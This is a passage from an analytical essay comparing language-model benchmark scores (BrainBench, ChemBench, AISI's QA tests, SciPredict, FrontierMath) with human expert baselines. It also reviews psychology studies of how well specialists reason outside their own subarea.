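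BrainBench may also give specialists little chance to use what they know. The findings were new, so nobody could answer from a textbook, and participants couldn't look anything up. Luo and colleagues also dropped every answer where the participant recognised the abstract. This was necessary in a test of prediction, but specialists are the most likely to have read a new paper on their topic, so the rule removed some of the items on which they would have done best.

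Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, from scratch only on neuroscience papers. The smallest version, with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned), scored 63%, about the same as the neuroscientists. A version six times as large scored 72%. TinyLlama, a somewhat larger model without this special training, scored 70.5%. So a small model can beat the neuroscientists' average after training on either neuroscience alone or a broad range of text.

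Further training on specialist text added little to a stronger model. Luo and colleagues further trained Mistral 7B, a general model with 7 billion parameters, on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, and its score rose by 3%. This is close to the neuroscientists' gain of 2.8 points from high self-rated expertise, though that may be a coincidence. Mistral's original training data probably already included a good deal of neuroscience, and the extra papers covered the whole discipline rather than one subarea.

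The models used the details of each study's background and methods, rather than merely spotting odd sentences. Their scores dropped sharply when they saw only the sentence with the altered result, and also when the researchers mixed in sentences from other abstracts in the same branch of neuroscience. But the models may not have used those details as a neuroscientist would. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) describes models that learned from scientific text in reverse order and still did very well on BrainBench. Across the 200 items, the correlation between difficulty for people and difficulty for a model was also only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. Some of that gap is due to noise, since each item's human score depends on about five answers.

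The models scored 81.4%, so the results were predictable enough for someone to do better than the neuroscientists. Either human specialists lack the information that made this score possible, or they could not use it in a short online task, or the top fifth included too few specialists.

The loose matching of people to topics and the small sample are enough to explain the 2.8-point gain. BrainBench is therefore not proof that a neuroscientist's knowledge carries over to neighbouring fields, or that it falls off steeply. The trial data are public, so researchers could plot accuracy against the full scale of expertise ratings. A better test would give each neuroscientist several abstracts from their own subarea and several from others. Including a group of laypeople would also help show how much of the 63.4% comes from training in neuroscience and how much from general reasoning about scientific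 prose.

### Nineteen chemists across chemistry

Unlike BrainBench, the chemistry test ChemBench has questions spread across its discipline and sorted by topic. Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities of large language models*. Its 2,788 questions range from general chemistry to specialised fields such as inorganic, analytical and technical chemistry. The researchers surveyed 19 chemists "of different specializations" on a balanced subset of 236 questions. For part of the survey, the chemists could use tools such as web search and ChemDraw, a program for drawing molecules.

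OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, got almost twice as many questions right as the best of the chemists, and many other models beat the chemists' average. These scores are averages over topics from all over chemistry, so a specialist can score far below a model overall and still beat it on the topics they work on, as in the invented field with ten subareas.

The published breakdown by topic treats the chemists as a single group. It compares humans with models in analytical chemistry, for instance, but does not compare analytical chemists with other chemists, so it can't show whether chemists do worse outside their specialty. Access to web search also makes the results harder to interpret. Mirza and colleagues note that the chemists looked up the answers to some knowledge-intensive questions in specialised databases, and a chemist who can look up a compound's hazards needs to know less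 toxicology.

Chemists did very badly on one part of ChemBench, a set of questions from a German examination on the rules for selling dangerous chemicals. On the sample that Mirza and colleagues used, the human experts scored 3%, compared with 71% for GPT-4 and 61% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This looks like a dramatic case of narrow expertise, because regulation is close to chemistry and many chemists handle dangerous substances.

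But 3% is far below what guessing would give on ordinary four-option questions. Strict marking probably explains some of the gap, since ChemBench gives no credit for partly correct answers. Mirza and colleagues warn that the choice of questions affected these results. The exam also tests rules that people normally study just before taking it, so a chemist's score is better evidence of whether they have prepared for a licence than of how broad their knowledge of chemistry is.

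Many of the models were uneven too, doing relatively well in general and technical chemistry and worse in analytical chemistry and in toxicity and safety. When asked how many signals a compound would produce in a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrum, which chemists use to work out molecular structure, o1-preview was right only 22% of the time. This part of the test was harder for the models than for the chemists, because the chemists saw a drawing of each compound, while the models received a line of text and had to infer the compound's symmetry from it.

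Some of what ChemBench lacks might be recoverable from its existing answers. If all 19 chemists answered all 236 questions, and about an eighth of the questions fell within each chemist's specialty, there would be about 560 answers from inside a specialty and 3,900 from outside. That would be enough to detect a drop of roughly five points outside a specialty, if the answers were independent. Because specialists in different topics would have answered the same questions, a researcher could also correct for differences in difficulty between topics. The correction would be rough, since there would be only a few specialists in each topic among the 19 chemists.

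### The differences side by side

The scores from SecureBio's tests and BrainBench are on different scales, but a rough conversion makes them easier to compare. Each virology question has six statements, so the experts' 22.2% corresponds to about 78% accuracy per statement, and the internet-only novices' 5.1% to about 61%. Guessing gives 50% on a single statement, as on BrainBench. On this scale, the virologists were about 17 points ahead of the novices, while the neuroscientists with the highest self-rated expertise were 3.5 points ahead of other neuroscientists.

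Most of a specialist's advantage may come from general training in the discipline and only a little from the subarea, but the two tests measure different skills. Scores on the virology test depend on practical experience with particular methods, which someone in a neighbouring specialty may well lack, while BrainBench tests prediction from a written summary. The comparison would be much firmer if other biologists took the virology test or laypeople took BrainBench.

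In the table, the outside score for BrainBench is the calculated average of the lower four fifths.

| Test | Inside group | Outside group | Inside score | Outside score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | Virologists in their own subareas | Novices with internet | 22.2% | 5.1% | 17.1 points |
| Human Pathogen | Biologists in their own subareas | Novices with internet | 31.0% | 10.4% | 20.6 points |
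| Molecular Biology | Biologists in their own subareas | Novices with internet | 32.5% | below 25.3% | more than 7.2 points |
| BrainBench | Top fifth by self-rated expertise on the item | Other neuroscientists | 66.2% | 62.7% | 3.5 points (about −4 to +11) |
| ChemBench | Chemists on their own topics | Chemists on other topics | Not separated | Not separated | Not measured |

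## Comparing a model with one specialist, a mixed group or a team

ChemBench gave a single average score for 19 chemists with different specialties. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also averages over a group of scientists, and on that basis it describes models as far beyond PhD level in biology. Whether they are depends a good deal on which people they are compared with.

### PhD holders on AISI's science questions

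AISI has two private tests, Biology QA and Chemistry QA, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. They cover general knowledge, experimental design, laboratory techniques and the output of computational tools. Human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

AISI's blog post *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the average score of biology PhD holders at 40–50%, but a chart caption in the same post gives 38%. The full report gives approximately 40–50% as the range of PhD holders' scores across both tests, which looks like a rounded version of 38% and 48%. The post seems to have applied that range to biology alone, so 38% is probably the right figure.

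The experts' baseline score of 38% in biology matters because AISI plots models' scores relative to it. In 2025, the best models scored 60% above that baseline, or about 61% (38 × 1.6). In 2022, models scored 40% below it, or about 23%. AISI (2024) reported in May 2024 that several models had answered over 600 chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with PhD-level training.

The experts had PhDs in biology or chemistry or were what AISI calls "equivalent professionals", such as someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Such a person may know a lot about dangerous pathogens but have little recent laboratory experience. In its description of the baseline, AISI does not say how many people took part or whether each answered only questions from their own subarea.

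If it was a matched baseline, the models are well ahead of biologists even in the biologists' own subareas. If everyone answered questions from all over biology, specialists may do much better than 38% on their own topics, as in the invented field with ten subareas. Suppose a fraction f of each person's questions fell within their own subarea, and the model did equally well in every subarea. For the specialists to equal the model on their own topics, their fall-off would have to be

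fall-off needed = (model's score − experts' average) / (1 − f)

If f is one fifth, the required fall-off is 23 / 0.8, or about 29 points. Specialists would then score 61% in their own subareas and 32% elsewhere, which is not absurd. AISI also reports results for the troubleshooting questions alone. Experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry, and the best models scored almost 90% higher than the biology experts, or about 83%. For specialists to match that in their own subareas, their scores would have to be about 49 points lower elsewhere. So specialists could be as good as the models on Biology QA without an unmatched baseline showing it, but on the troubleshooting questions this would require a much steeper fall-off.

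Grading may also affect the comparison. Each answer is a few hundred words long, and a language model grades it against guidance that experts wrote. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, a post on AISI's methods by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, includes sample instructions for the grader to treat the guidance as exhaustive, so a correct answer that the guidance does not mention gets no credit. These experts can therefore lose marks for a defensible opinion, much as virologists can under a consensus answer key. Long answers probably score higher because they mention more of the listed points, and models can write them without getting tired. AISI does check its grader for bias against human answers by comparing its grades with those of human experts.

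### Predicting experiments in a matched subdomain

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tried to match people to questions much more closely. Their test has 405 tasks drawn from physics, chemistry and biology papers that appeared after 31 March 2025, when the training data of the tested models had already ended. Each task describes an experiment and asks for its result. About 40% of the tasks are multiple-choice questions, 32% ask for an answer in words, and 28% ask for a number within an accepted range. Answers are graded against the experimenters' findings, so specialists don't lose marks for disagreeing with colleagues.

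The tasks fall into 33 subdomains, such as catalysis, immunology and plasma physics. Sehwag and colleagues write that they assigned each task to people whose "area of active research expertise" covered it. About 74% of the participants had a doctorate, 18% a master's and 8% a bachelor's degree. Biologists made up 49% of the group, chemists 33% and physicists 18%. These percentages fit a group of 39 people, which would include only seven physicists.

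Seven physicists are too few to include an active specialist in each of nine physics subdomains, and the published list of who answered what shows a looser match between participants' fields and their questions than the text describes. The fields listed include zoology for questions on quantum and atomic physics, software engineering for immunology, and oceanography for pharmacology. Some of these participants may have had a second specialty that the list omits, but SciPredict's baseline still seems to lie between one from matched specialists and one from a mixed group.

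The experts were right about 20% of the time, and the 15 models scored between 14% and 26%. The experts scored 26.00% in physics, 23.15% in biology and 8.82% in chemistry, which correspond to 26 correct answers out of 100, 47 out of 203, and 9 out of 102. The totals add up to exactly 405, so one person probably answered each task, and each participant probably answered about ten. In that case, a 95% confidence interval for the overall human score is about 17% to 24%, so the best model's lead is close to what chance could produce.

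The experts' scores are also not far above what guessing would earn. Someone who guessed on every multiple-choice question, with three or four options each, and got everything else wrong would score about 10% to 13%. If chemistry has the same mix of question formats as the rest of the test, the chemists did no better than this. Chemists can know their field and still score this low, because the results were new and some experiments are worth doing precisely because nobody can predict how they will turn out.

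The experts could tell fairly well which results were predictable. Before they knew the answers, they rated how feasible predicting each outcome was without doing the experiment, on a scale from 1 to 5. They were right about 5% of the time on tasks they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time on tasks they gave the highest. Models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave. Since the experts averaged only 20% overall, at most about a fifth of the tasks could have received their top rating. On those tasks a researcher could rely on the expert's answer, but a model's rating didn't indicate when its answer was reliable.

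### Eight teams on FrontierMath

Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the design and results of a 2025 competition in which people worked in teams. AISI and Sehwag and colleagues did not let experts work together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, brought about forty people to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and divided them into eight teams of four or five. The teams worked on 23 problems from FrontierMath, a benchmark that then had 300 mathematics problems, some hard even for winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

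Teams had four and a half hours and could use the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside the team. Seven problems were accessible to a strong undergraduate and worth one point each. The other sixteen were worth two points each and came from topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, subjects Epoch chose to suit the participants. A team earned an extra point for each of the five categories in which it solved a problem. The top three teams won between $400 and $1,000, and the other participants received $150 each.

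| Who answered | Problems solved, out of 23 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Teams, typical range | 3 to 6 | 13–26% |
| Average team | about 4.4 | 19% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| At least one of the eight teams | 8 | 35% |

OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model on FrontierMath at the time, solved five problems, about half a problem more than the average team. Together, the eight teams solved those five and three others. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five as o4-mini.

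The 35% is a generous estimate of a panel's score because Epoch counted a problem as solved if any of the eight teams got it right. A real panel would have to choose one answer to submit from as many as eight. Extra attempts also raise the score even when no team has special knowledge. If each of eight equally able teams had an independent 5% chance of solving a problem, at least one would solve it 34% of the time (1 − 0.95^8). Epoch compares the 35% to "pass@8", which counts a problem as solved if any of a model's eight attempts succeeds, and points out that o4-mini had only one attempt per problem.

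The teams tended to solve the same problems. An average score of 19% means about 35 correct answers across all the teams, and these fell on only eight problems, so on average more than four teams solved each of those eight. If the teams had been independent, each with a 19% chance on every problem, together they would have solved about 81% of the problems.

In another respect, the combined score may underestimate what a panel could do. No team had an expert in each of the four advanced subjects, and undergraduates made up about half of most teams. A doctoral student could count as an "expert" in their preferred subject. A panel of established specialists, one for each subject, might have solved some of the fifteen problems that no team solved. Epoch estimates human performance on the competition problems at 20–30%, which is between the average team's score and the combined score.

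Specialist knowledge seems to have played a small part in these results. Epoch notes that only eight of the 23 problems require no more than an undergraduate background, and that the eight teams together solved six of these (75%). They therefore solved only two of the other fifteen, although Epoch had chosen the advanced problems with the participants in mind. One possible reason is lack of time. Participants who answered a survey had spent an average of 40 minutes on their favourite problem, and a team that worked through the problems one at a time would have had less than 12 minutes for each. A panel of specialists with a week might do much better, but it is hard to estimate how much better from this competition.

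Epoch's account does not break the scores down by whether a problem was in a mathematician's own subarea, so the competition does not measure how much performance drops outside it. Mathematicians' published remarks are also too general to show this. At another meeting in 2025, mathematicians tried to find problems that o4-mini could not solve, and Scientific American reports that they eventually found ten. Yang Hui He of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences compared the model's work to that of a "very, very good graduate student". This compares the model with one person but does not specify whether that person is working on a familiar topic.

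Epoch also tried to estimate how people would score on the whole benchmark, which has a smaller share of research-level problems than the competition had. Weighting the results by difficulty raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But the same weighting put o4-mini at about 37%, although it actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch doubts the method for that reason, and the human estimates may also be too high.

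### Guidance on human baselines

McCaslin and colleagues cite Wei and colleagues' (2025) complaint that developers describe a model as above the human average without defining how expert the humans were. In their own standard, McCaslin and colleagues require details of the participants and ask developers to describe how the human test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible and offer another point of comparison.

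Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend basing recruitment on the purpose of the comparison. Experts with plenty of time and web access can represent the upper limit of human ability, while novices with little time are closer to ordinary users working without a model. AISI found it helpful to agree on the choice of group in advance with the people who would use the results, because officials may not worry if a model beats a group they consider weak.

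Payment schemes can discourage experts from attempting hard questions. AISI found that when participants were paid for each answer, with a bonus for each correct one, some typed a short wrong answer to questions that looked too hard and moved on. This would lower an expert baseline most on the hardest questions. Epoch awarded prizes instead of paying per answer, but a team that wanted to win still had a reason to abandon a hard problem for an easier one. AISI's remedies are to work with people it already knows and to ask colleagues how they would exploit a payment scheme before using it in a large experiment.

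The smaller the difference a tester needs to detect, the more answers the test requires. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen recommend a power calculation, which estimates how much data a study needs for a good chance of detecting a difference of a given size. For example, a tester would need roughly 380 independent answers from each side to have an 80% chance of telling a human score of 38% from a model score of 48%.

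Answers from the same person are not independent, because an able participant does well on many questions. If N is the total number of answers, m the number per person, and ρ the correlation between one person's answers, then

effective number of answers = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ were 0.1, SciPredict's 405 answers from 39 people would give about as much information as 209 independent answers. The confidence interval for the human score would widen to roughly 15% to 26%, which covers almost the whole range of the models' scores. Recruiting more people would narrow the interval more than giving each participant more questions. It would also make a matched baseline easier to build, since 39 people across 33 subdomains is little more than one specialist for each.

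Giving a model and a person the same time and tools can be unfair to either one. A short session favours the model. On FrontierMath, o4-mini took about 5 to 20 minutes per problem, and Epoch cites work on machine-learning tasks in which people kept improving with more time after models had stopped. In SciPredict, Sehwag and colleagues switched off the models' web search because a model could otherwise have found the paper that reported the result.

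### One specialist or a panel

Someone deciding whether to ask a model or an expert usually has only one expert to ask. A doctoral student whose experiment has failed can ask a colleague down the corridor, but can't gather ten specialists from ten laboratories. AISI considers this kind of situation when it compares a model's advice on laboratory photographs with what a PhD student in a relevant laboratory could offer. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on three sets of questions with images, and AISI first saw models outperform experts on such questions in mid-2025.

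For that user, the fair comparison is with the person they would actually consult. If they can find someone who works on the problem, a matched baseline is appropriate. If they can only ask a supervisor from a neighbouring field, the relevant score is the one the supervisor gets outside their own subarea, which may be much lower. A user with questions from several fields would need several specialists or have to accept one specialist's guesses. SciPredict suggests that a specialist can also indicate which predictions to trust, and this might make an expert with a slightly lower score more useful than a model.

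The argument for comparing a model with a panel of specialists is that institutions don't depend on one person's knowledge. A hospital refers patients from one department to another, and a regulator can appoint a committee. If a developer claims that its model knows more chemistry than chemists do, beating one chemist on topics outside that chemist's specialty is weak evidence, because no chemist claims to know the whole of chemistry. The choice of comparison also matters for security, because a well-funded weapons programme could hire several specialists. A model that outperforms each of them separately on the whole field might add little to what they know together.

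A panel costs many salaries and takes days to arrange a meeting, while a single model answers in minutes. These differences need not make the comparison unfair, because cost and speed can be reported separately from accuracy, and a buyer or regulator will want all three. An unequal number of attempts is a stronger objection. If eight teams each get a try and only the best answer counts, the model should also get eight tries, or the panel should have to agree on one answer.

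The best test of what experts know collectively is a panel that sends each question to the right specialist and submits a single answer. Averaging the scores of individuals who weren't matched to the questions underestimates their collective knowledge, while counting a question as correct if any of them gets it right overestimates it. The panel's score falls when questions go to the wrong specialist, and in the invented field it drops below the model's once more than 37.5% of questions are misdirected.

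## Experiments that give specialists problems from a neighbouring field

Since the early 1980s, psychologists have studied how specialists handle problems from a neighbouring field, often by asking them to think aloud while they work. These studies are small, and most record how people reasoned rather than how many answers they got right. But they test the fall-off claim more directly than the benchmarks do, because the researchers chose problems outside some participants' specialty.

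### Physicians on cases from another specialty

In *Domain Knowledge and Hypothesis Generation in Diagnostic Reasoning*, Joseph and Patel (1990) gave a case of a hormonal disorder to nine senior physicians at McGill University. Four were endocrinologists, who specialise in such disorders, and five were cardiologists. All had practised in their specialty for five to ten years. A computer showed the case one segment at a time, and the physicians said what they were thinking after each one.

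The cardiologists picked out the relevant findings about as well as the endocrinologists did. But *Problem Representation and Hypothesis Generation in Diagnostic Reasoning*, a shorter paper by Joseph and Patel on the same comparison, reports that the endocrinologists reasoned more efficiently and formed a more coherent picture of the problem.

Everyone worked on the same endocrine case, so the five cardiologists may simply have been weaker diagnosticians. In *The robustness of medical expertise*, Rikers, Schmidt and colleagues (2002) gave cardiologists and pulmonologists (lung specialists) cases from inside and outside their own specialty. Both groups were faster and more accurate on cases from their own specialty, so a difference in general ability between the groups can't explain the result.

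This is the clearest evidence here that accuracy falls just outside a specialty. However, the physicians' recall of the cases and their explanations of the underlying disease did not differ significantly, and Rikers and colleagues concluded that specialists do not handle outside cases in a qualitatively different way. Cardiology and pulmonology are also unusually close, because heart and lung disease share symptoms such as breathlessness, and specialists in each regularly have to consider the other's diagnoses. A psychiatrist's accuracy might fall much more on a lung case.

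A later experiment, *Clinical case processing by medical experts and subexperts* (Rikers, Winkel and colleagues, 2003), also included advanced medical students. The cardiologists differed from the pulmonologists and students mainly in processing the same parts of a cardiology case faster and more accurately. The researchers had expected the cardiologists to concentrate on different parts of the case from the other two groups.

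Specialists can also make mistakes by interpreting a case from another field as if it belonged to their own. In *Domain Specificity and Knowledge Utilization in Diagnostic Explanation*, Patel, Arocha and Groen asked cardiologists, psychiatrists and surgeons to explain cases from inside and outside their specialties. The physicians interpreted each case through the part that was familiar to them, so in an unfamiliar case they could end up fluently explaining a minor part of the problem.

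### Political scientists and historians

*The Generality/Specificity of Expertise in Scientific Reasoning* (Schunn and Anderson, 1999) summarises a study that James Voss and two colleagues published in 1983. Participants had to imagine that they were in charge of Soviet agriculture and had to increase production after several years of poor harvests. Voss and his colleagues compared four groups: political scientists who specialised in the Soviet Union, political scientists who worked on other regions such as Latin America, chemistry professors, and undergraduates taking a course on Soviet domestic policy.

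Both groups of political scientists spent a long time working out what the problem was, and then proposed a few abstract solutions. The chemists and undergraduates moved quickly to many concrete ones. But only the specialists on the Soviet Union supported their solutions with long chains of argument. The other political scientists' arguments were short, like the chemists' and undergraduates'.

A long argument about Soviet farming could still be wrong. The chemists' results are also hard to interpret because, as Schunn and Anderson point out, the chemists may have had the same analytical skills as the political scientists but lacked the knowledge needed to use them on this problem.

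In *Reading Abraham Lincoln*, Wineburg (1998) had two history professors think aloud while reading seven documents about Lincoln's views on race, including extracts from his debates with his political rival Stephen Douglas and a religious defence of slavery. One professor had spent his career on Lincoln and the Civil War. The other, also an American historian, had covered the Civil War for his doctoral examinations but had since worked on other topics and had not studied it extensively.

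| | Lincoln specialist | Other historian |
|---|---|---|
| Total reading time | 165 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Time until he defined the key issues | 4 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Remarks that supplied historical context | 61% | 31% |
| Admissions of ignorance or confusion | 7 | 21 |
| References back to earlier documents | 3 | 20 |

The specialist could place a speech by Lincoln between two battles and recall a quarrel between an abolitionist and his son. The other historian knew few such facts. When he reached the religious defence of slavery, he searched the earlier documents to see whether Lincoln had also argued from God's will. After looking back eight times, he concluded that Lincoln had based his case on the natural rights in the Declaration of Independence. In Wineburg's account, he finished the task with about the same understanding that the specialist had at the start.

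Wineburg and a colleague had earlier given the same documents to 14 college students training to become teachers. Some took Lincoln's words at face value. Others explained his apparent contradictions with ideas from modern politics, such as speech writers and spin doctors. The second historian was short of facts about Lincoln, but unlike the students, he treated a contradiction as a possible sign that he himself did not understand the nineteenth century well enough.

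Wineburg had hoped to reverse the comparison by having the Lincoln specialist read documents from the other historian's field, but the professors were too busy. The contrast between the two men may therefore partly reflect their personalities. The task also suited someone with good methods and few facts, because Wineburg had chosen seven relevant documents from more than three hundred and the second historian didn't have to find them. Participants in the long virology exercise had a similar advantage when the organisers gave them the right paper.

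In *Two Texts, Three Readers*, Leinhardt and Young (1996) had two historians each read a document central to their own research and one central to the other's. A third historian read both documents as a control. According to Wineburg, the historians fitted their own documents into larger theories and relied on more general problem-solving strategies when they read outside their specialty. But each had already studied the document they chose, so it is hard to separate familiarity with the field from familiarity with the text.

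### Psychologists designing experiments

Designing an experiment is closer to scientists' everyday work. In *How experts solve a novel problem within their domain of expertise*, Schraagen (1990) asked 19 people to design a study for the manufacturer of Coca-Cola, which wanted to know what people taste when they drink it. Four had at least ten years' experience of experiments in sensory psychology, which covers taste. Three others had spent at least ten years designing experiments in other areas. The rest were graduate students and undergraduates in experimental psychology or research methods.

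| Group | People | Minutes spent | Designs proposed | Share of statements about design principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory psychologists | 4 | 14 | 4.2 | 7% |
| Experienced designers from other areas | 3 | 13 | 3.0 | 22% |
| Graduate students | 3 | 9 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Undergraduates | 9 | 5 | 1.0 | 20% |

Design principles are general precautions, such as varying the order in which people taste the drinks. Schraagen predicted that sensory psychologists would build these precautions into their designs without mentioning them, while experienced designers from other areas would have to think of them explicitly. The percentages fit the prediction, although the differences were only marginally significant.

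Schraagen also tracked the order in which people worked. An orderly designer first tries to understand the problem, then selects a standard type of study, fills in the details, and checks for unwanted influences on the results. Both experienced groups moved mostly between neighbouring steps in this sequence, while the undergraduates' movements looked almost random. The designers from other areas knew the sequence but often had to go back, and they switched steps more than twice as often as the sensory psychologists (45% against 20% of the time). Schraagen classified all the statements without a second coder, which makes these figures less reliable.

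*How experts solve a novel problem in experimental design* (Schraagen, 1993) reports that the designers from other areas worked in an orderly way, but specialists in taste research judged their designs considerably worse than the sensory psychologists'. Schunn and Anderson describe the weaker designs as perfectly logical but unlikely to work, for various practical reasons. Schraagen writes that when designers work outside their specialty, the "form of reasoning remains intact" but its content suffers.

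Schunn and Anderson thought the cola task was more like engineering than science and gave participants no chance to learn from results, so they built a simulated psychology laboratory on a computer. Participants had to explain the spacing effect, the finding that people remember material better when they spread out their study sessions. The computer showed them two theories. In one, spreading out study links a memory to more varied surroundings. In the other, the mind forgets material more slowly when it comes up at longer intervals, because the mind expects to need it for longer. For each experiment, participants chose values for six variables, predicted the outcome and then saw simulated results. They had 40 minutes and could run more than one experiment.

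Four of the participants were professors who had done much of their research on memory. Another six were professors of social or developmental psychology who had done little or none. The two groups had published similar numbers of journal articles, an average of 41 and 36, but the memory researchers averaged 20 works on memory and the others 1.5. Schunn and Anderson also included 30 undergraduates, whom they divided by their scores on a mathematics entrance test.

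| Measure | Memory researchers | Other psychologists | Undergraduates, higher maths scores | Undergraduates, lower maths scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments run, on average | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Mentioned the theories while designing experiments | 100% | 100% | 64% | 6% |
| Based a conclusion about a theory on opinion alone | 0% | 0% | 39% | 33% |
| Correct conclusions about single variables | 94% | 82% | 78% | 73% |
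| Ran an experiment with all results near the top or bottom of the scale | 0% | 17% | 14% | 25% |

Schunn and Anderson sorted the skills they could measure into ten that should be useful in most of psychology and three that require knowledge of memory research. The memory researchers and the other psychology professors were equally good at the ten general skills, and both groups were far ahead of the undergraduates. On the three specific skills, the memory researchers did much better than everyone else, and the other professors did no better than the undergraduates.

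The difference affected the conclusions people reached. The simulated results ruled out the theory about surroundings. All four memory researchers rejected it, but far fewer of the other participants did. Seeing the results of their own experiments did not make up for the other psychologists' lack of specialist knowledge about memory.

Accuracy for single variables was 12 points lower outside the specialty (82% compared with 94%), but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. This gap may also understate how much accuracy specialists usually lose outside their field, because Schunn and Anderson chose a problem without jargon that an undergraduate could understand. They accept that memory researchers also need to know earlier theories and experiments, which their task did not test.

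### What specialists lose and what they keep

| Study | Inside the specialty | Outside it | Weaker outside the specialty | About as good outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joseph and Patel | 4 endocrinologists | 5 cardiologists | Efficient diagnosis, a coherent picture of the case | Picking out relevant findings |
| Rikers and colleagues (2002) | Cardiologists and pulmonologists on their own cases | The same physicians on other cases | Speed and accuracy | Recall, explanation of the disease |
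| Voss and colleagues | Soviet specialists | Other political scientists | Long supporting arguments | Analysis of the problem, abstract solutions |
| Wineburg | 1 Lincoln specialist | 1 other historian | Facts, early interpretation | Questioning and comparing sources |
| Schraagen | 4 sensory psychologists | 3 other designers | Workable designs | Orderly planning |
| Schunn and Anderson | 4 memory researchers | 6 other psychologists | Choosing informative variables and values | Using theories, reading results |

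When specialists work on problems from a neighbouring field, the knowledge they lack is mostly about particular cases: what usually happens, what tends to go wrong, and which explanation to try first. The knowledge they can still use is mostly about method. The usual explanation is that practice teaches specialists both, but only method is much use in another field.

According to the theory, medical students first learn biology in detail and can explain a patient's symptoms only by working through a chain of causes. For example, a weak heart pumps less blood, pressure rises in the vessels of the lungs, fluid leaks into the lungs, and the patient becomes breathless. After seeing enough patients, a physician no longer needs the chain and thinks simply of heart failure. Schmidt and Rikers (2007), in *How expertise develops in medicine*, call this encapsulated knowledge because the clinical concept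 includes the biological details.

According to the same theory, physicians form "illness scripts" as they gain experience. Each script is a typical story of how a disease arises, what goes wrong in the body and what follows. When a new patient's case resembles the story, a few findings are enough to bring the whole script to mind. The physician can then check the remaining findings against it instead of working out an explanation from the beginning.

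Physicians form scripts from the patients they see, so a cardiologist has many for heart disease and few for thyroid disorders. An unfamiliar case requires slower reasoning from general principles. *Clinical problem solving and diagnostic decision making*, a review of research on diagnosis, likewise reports that physicians can solve easy cases by recognising a pattern but have to test hypotheses systematically on hard ones, and that whether a case is easy depends on what the particular physician knows.

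Experimental methods can work without many facts about the topic. Schunn and Anderson express them as if-then rules. One general rule is that if a variable has no bearing on the theories being tested, the experimenter should hold it constant. A social psychologist can follow this rule in a memory experiment after reading a short description of the theories.

Other methods transfer only in part, because using them requires facts about the specific field. Every trained psychologist knows not to run a memory test so easy that everyone gets full marks, because the results can't show which way of studying is better. But a psychologist without experience of memory experiments can follow this rule and still choose a delay or a kind of test that makes it too easy. Investigating surprising results also requires knowledge of the field, because someone with no expectations won't notice a surprise.

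An expert's methods can sometimes make up for knowing less about a topic. Wineburg cites a case from the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld, who gave a geometry problem to an expert in number theory who had not studied geometry for years. The expert first said that he did not know where to start, but he eventually solved the problem, while a group of college students who knew more about the topic did not solve it.

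Rikers, Schmidt and Boshuizen (2002), in *On the constraints of encapsulated knowledge*, predicted from the medical part of the theory that specialists outside their field would have to fall back on elaborate biological reasoning. But in the study of cardiologists and pulmonologists, explanations of cases inside and outside the physicians' specialty did not differ significantly. Perhaps general medical training leaves every physician with usable, if less precise, scripts for common diseases in neighbouring specialties. This would fit the finding that the physicians reasoned in the same way on outside cases but less quickly and accurately. It would also mean that the loss of speed and accuracy depends on how often a specialist still sees the neighbouring field's problems, and not only on where they trained.

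### Do specialists fall to the level of outsiders?

A strong version of the claim that knowledge falls off outside a specialty is that specialists who leave their subarea know no more than people from a different discipline. Researchers have taken both sides. Dinsmore and colleagues, in the *Journal of Expertise*, contrast the idea that experts remain "intelligent novices" on unfamiliar problems with a view they attribute to Voss, that experts lose their advantage on them.

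Voss's study of Soviet agriculture, the only one described here that included scientists from another discipline, supports both views. The political scientists who did not specialise in the Soviet Union argued no more deeply than the chemists, but they analysed the problem much more thoroughly. Schunn and Anderson found the same pattern among psychologists, although their outsiders were undergraduates rather than scientists from another field.

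The strong claim is false as a general statement, but it may be true of tests that depend almost entirely on specific knowledge. A scientist who remembers general methods but has forgotten the details will do fairly well when asked to plan a study, and badly when asked why a particular reagent failed. The Virology Capabilities Test consists largely of questions of the second kind, so an immunologist who took it might well score closer to the novices' 5% than to the virologists' 22%.

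Schunn and Anderson counted the skills that they could assess reliably with their task, so the totals of ten general and three specific skills don't measure how much expertise transfers. A task with more jargon and a longer research literature would have given specific knowledge more weight.

A more basic limitation is the small number of people tested. Joseph and Patel, Wineburg, Schraagen, and Schunn and Anderson tested 28 specialists in total, 13 inside their specialty and 15 outside it. Think-aloud sessions produce a lot of data on each person, but with so few people they can't show how much specialists differ from one another. Wineburg's significance tests, for example, compare only two historians. They can show that these two men behaved differently across the documents, but not that Lincoln specialists in general differ from other historians.

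Studies with small groups can also miss real losses. Suppose all four memory researchers had used a skill and only two of the six other psychologists had. Under Fisher's exact test, which Schunn and Anderson used for yes-or-no measures, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so it would not meet the usual 5% threshold. They knew this and marked differences up to a threshold of 20%. The finding that general skills transfer is better supported than any single comparison, because both groups of professors scored near the top of the scale on the ten skills together. But the study could easily have missed a moderate loss on one or two of those skills.

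### Whether specialists know where their knowledge ends

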